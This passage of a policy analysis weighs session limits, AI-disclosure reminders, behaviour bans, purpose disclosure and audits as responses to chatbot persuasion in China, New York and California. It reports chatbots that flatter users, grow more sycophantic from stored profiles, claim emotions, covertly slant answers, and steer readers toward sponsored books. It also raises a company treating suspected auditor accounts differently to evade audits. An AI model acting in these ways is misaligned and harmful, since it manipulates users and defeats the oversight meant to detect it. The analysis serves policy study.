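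China's rules come closest to regulating persuasion directly. Article 8 bans providers from using psychological manipulation to lead users into unreasonable decisions that harm their legitimate interests. The ban applies from the first message, regardless of the two-hour reminder. But it would probably not cover an honest argument for a tax policy, or even a one-sided argument, if the user's decision harmed nobody's interests.

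Many of the chatbots in persuasion experiments might not be covered by these laws. A campaign's chatbot that argues for a ballot measure is hardly a companion, and it can persuade people without a continuing emotional relationship. California also exempts bots used only for productivity or a business's operations, so its law wouldn't require reminders for most staff who review AI output at work.

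### A nine-minute conversation

The average conversation in the study by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues was too short to trigger a three-hour notice. Someone would have to hold twenty such conversations in a row to see it. A person who had one such conversation every day would spend about 55 hours a year talking to the chatbot without seeing the notice. That person would see New York's notice at the start of an interaction, but it doesn't mention persuasion.

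Attachment can also grow in sessions far shorter than three hours. Participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues became sadder about stopping, even though their daily chats totaled only 100 to 200 minutes over four weeks. That is about as much time as a single evening of use that would trigger one notice.

Stopping a very long conversation may not reduce persuasion much either, because the early claims seem to matter most. If persuasion rises logarithmically with the number of claims, as in the study of debaters by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, each doubling of the claims adds about the same amount of persuasion. Cutting a conversation from 60 turns to 30 would remove only about as much persuasion as cutting one from four turns to two. This comparison is a rough guide, because researchers haven't tested whether the pattern holds in conversations that long.

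Nor does a short break undo the persuasion that has already happened. About 40% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. If people lost the same proportion every day, about 97% would remain the next morning:

0.4^(1/30) ≈ 0.97

The true figure is probably lower, because opinions seem to revert fastest at first. Still, a break of ten minutes or even a night is unlikely to return someone to their original view.

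### Other kinds of exposure

Limits might do more about some kinds of exposure than others.

| Kind of exposure | What a limit could do | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| A long conversation | Shorten it and clear the model's context | The arguments the person has already heard |
| A repeated claim | Reduce repetitions within a day | The same claim on later days or from other sources |
| Repeated contact with one chatbot | Reduce the total time, if there is a daily cap | Short daily chats, stored memory and trust |
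| Tiredness | End a session before the user loses sleep | Tiredness from work or other causes |

A daily cap could make repetition more effective. If a chatbot makes the same point ten times, a cap might spread those repetitions over several days, and spaced repetitions probably work better than ones made all at once. A cap would help only if it reduced the total number of repetitions enough to offset this.

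Clearing a conversation also has little effect on a chatbot that keeps a separate profile of the user. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, stored profiles increased agreement with users much more than records of conversations did. Microsoft's 2023 reset happened before such memory was common. To start each session fresh, a company would now also have to switch off the profile, which users might find more annoying than the interruption.

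The strongest argument for session limits is that they could protect users' sleep. Frenda and colleagues found that students who had stayed awake all night were much more willing to sign a false statement, but nobody has tested whether sleep loss also makes people more willing to accept an AI's claims. A limit that ended sessions at midnight would prevent some sleep loss, whether or not it affected persuasion.

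The legally required reminders are based on hours of use, not the time of day. Someone in New York who starts chatting at 11 p.m. will get the next notice at about 2 a.m. Under China's rules, the reminder would appear at about 1 a.m. A prompt at the user's usual bedtime would appear earlier, and wouldn't interrupt someone who used a chatbot for three hours on a Saturday afternoon.

### Do users take notice of reminders?

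People can easily learn to click through notices they see often, as Anthropic's testers may have done with a coding agent's permission requests. A notice every three hours is much rarer, so people should get used to it more slowly. But most of those testers missed the danger even when they had seen few requests.

The wording of a reminder also matters. A notice that says "this is an AI" is like the general warnings that made no detectable difference in the studies Ye and colleagues pooled. It doesn't help the user find the wrong claim in the last twenty messages.

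Reminding people that they are talking to an AI could also make them slightly easier to persuade, since people in Tomaino's experiments argued back less when they believed they were talking to one. Any such effect is probably small, because other studies found little difference and users of companion chatbots usually know already that they are talking to an AI. But very little evidence supports laws that rely on this reminder to protect people from persuasion.

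A suggestion to stop is more promising because it gives the user something to do. Vigilance research shows that short breaks help people who monitor screens for rare events. Someone who returns to a long conversation with a chatbot after a walk may notice a flaw in its argument that they had missed. But they may also still trust the chatbot as much as before, and ask it whether its argument was sound.

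### The costs of stopping people

Most users can dismiss a pop-up reminder with one click, so even a small benefit could justify it. A hard cap on conversation length needs better evidence. A generous cap would probably have gone unnoticed by most people in 2023, when Microsoft reported that only about 1% of Bing conversations had 50 or more messages. But people now use chatbots for much longer tasks, such as revising a report or debugging a program, and a cap that cleared the context would force them to explain the task again.

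The few people who reach a cap may also have different reasons for talking so long. One might be losing sleep over an imagined romance, another might be preparing for a court hearing without a lawyer, and a third might be in distress at night with nobody else to talk to. Abruptly cutting off the third person could be dangerous, so a cap would at least need an exception that connects people in distress to human help.

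Persuasion can also benefit people. Some conversations with AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories, and a limit on turns would cut those short along with the harmful ones.

Bans mainly burden young people. According to SiliconANGLE, Character.AI's ban affected about 10% of its 20 million users, or roughly two million people. Futurism reported strong interest in the change among users, including some who said they were minors. Some affected users may have moved to another service with fewer protections, so nobody can tell whether the ban reduced harm without tracking them there.

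### Restricting what a chatbot does

Rules about a chatbot's behaviour address persuasion better than rules about time because they can apply to a nine-minute conversation. New York enacted such a law on 28 October 2026. From 1 January 2027, companion chatbots may not flatter users under 18, encourage them to keep secrets, or suggest that the chatbot has emotions or a real relationship with them, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). The attorney general can sue companies that break the law.

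Some evidence supports targeting this behaviour. Flattery was associated with more persuasion in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, and it strengthened people's intentions to follow the AI's advice in the randomised trial by Ibrahim and colleagues. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the warmer models also claimed to have their own experiences, and the New York law would probably forbid making such claims to minors.

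Such a rule is harder to enforce than a timer. Justine Gluck, who compared earlier state laws in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (2026), told the Associated Press that several of New York's categories are broad or undefined. Telling a child that an essay is good may be honest feedback or flattery, depending on the essay. A cautious company might make its chatbot so cold that children get less encouragement from it than they would from a teacher.

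### Telling users about persuasion

Current notices disclose only that the chatbot is an AI, which most people know. They would be more useful if they also disclosed the chatbot's purpose. A user who knew that a company had instructed its chatbot to argue against universal basic income could discount those arguments or look for opposing ones.

But even disclosing the purpose has limits. In the study by Schoenegger and colleagues, Claude influenced quiz takers' answers even though they knew their adviser might mislead them. In the study by Salvi and colleagues, telling readers that a chatbot had steered them towards sponsored books had only a small effect, perhaps because they had already chosen.

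China's rules also encourage AI literacy, which means understanding how AI works and how to use it sensibly. Practice at checking answers is probably the useful part of such teaching, since judging whether a claim is true when first reading it seems to protect people from the effect of repetition, at least for a day or two. A course could also have students question a chatbot and then show them where it had misled them, copying the feedback in the experiments by Jones and colleagues.

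Training that makes people suspicious of every answer will also make them reject good ones. Feedback on both correct and incorrect advice should do more than a series of warnings to teach people how much to trust an answer.

### Independent audits

Audits could find persuasive behaviour without relying on users to notice it. ABC News reports that the California legislation signed in September 2026 requires chatbot developers to assess risks to children and undergo an independent compliance audit. China requires a safety assessment, which must cover how long people use the service, at launch and when the service reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. As described, neither requirement includes measuring how much the chatbot changes opinions.

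An auditor could do this by randomly assigning volunteers to discuss either a political issue or a neutral topic with the chatbot for nine minutes, then surveying both groups. The auditor would need about 120 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.36 SD, the size Velez and colleagues found for the overt conversation. Detecting their stealth effect of 0.034 SD would take about 13,600 people in each group and weeks of chatbot use. Adjusting for people's earlier opinions would lower both sample sizes, but the second test would still be very expensive.

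Studying the chatbot's answers directly would be a cheaper way to detect a faint slant. Velez and colleagues suggest that auditors regularly send it the same questions. Auditors could do this from accounts with different political profiles and check whether the facts and arguments changed with the profile. This could reveal a slant that no single user would notice, even one limited to a sentence or two. A company could still treat accounts differently if it suspected they belonged to auditors, so auditors would also need to see the chatbot's hidden instructions and a sample of real conversations. Sharing those conversations would require strong privacy protections, because the ones most relevant to attachment and influence are often the most personal.
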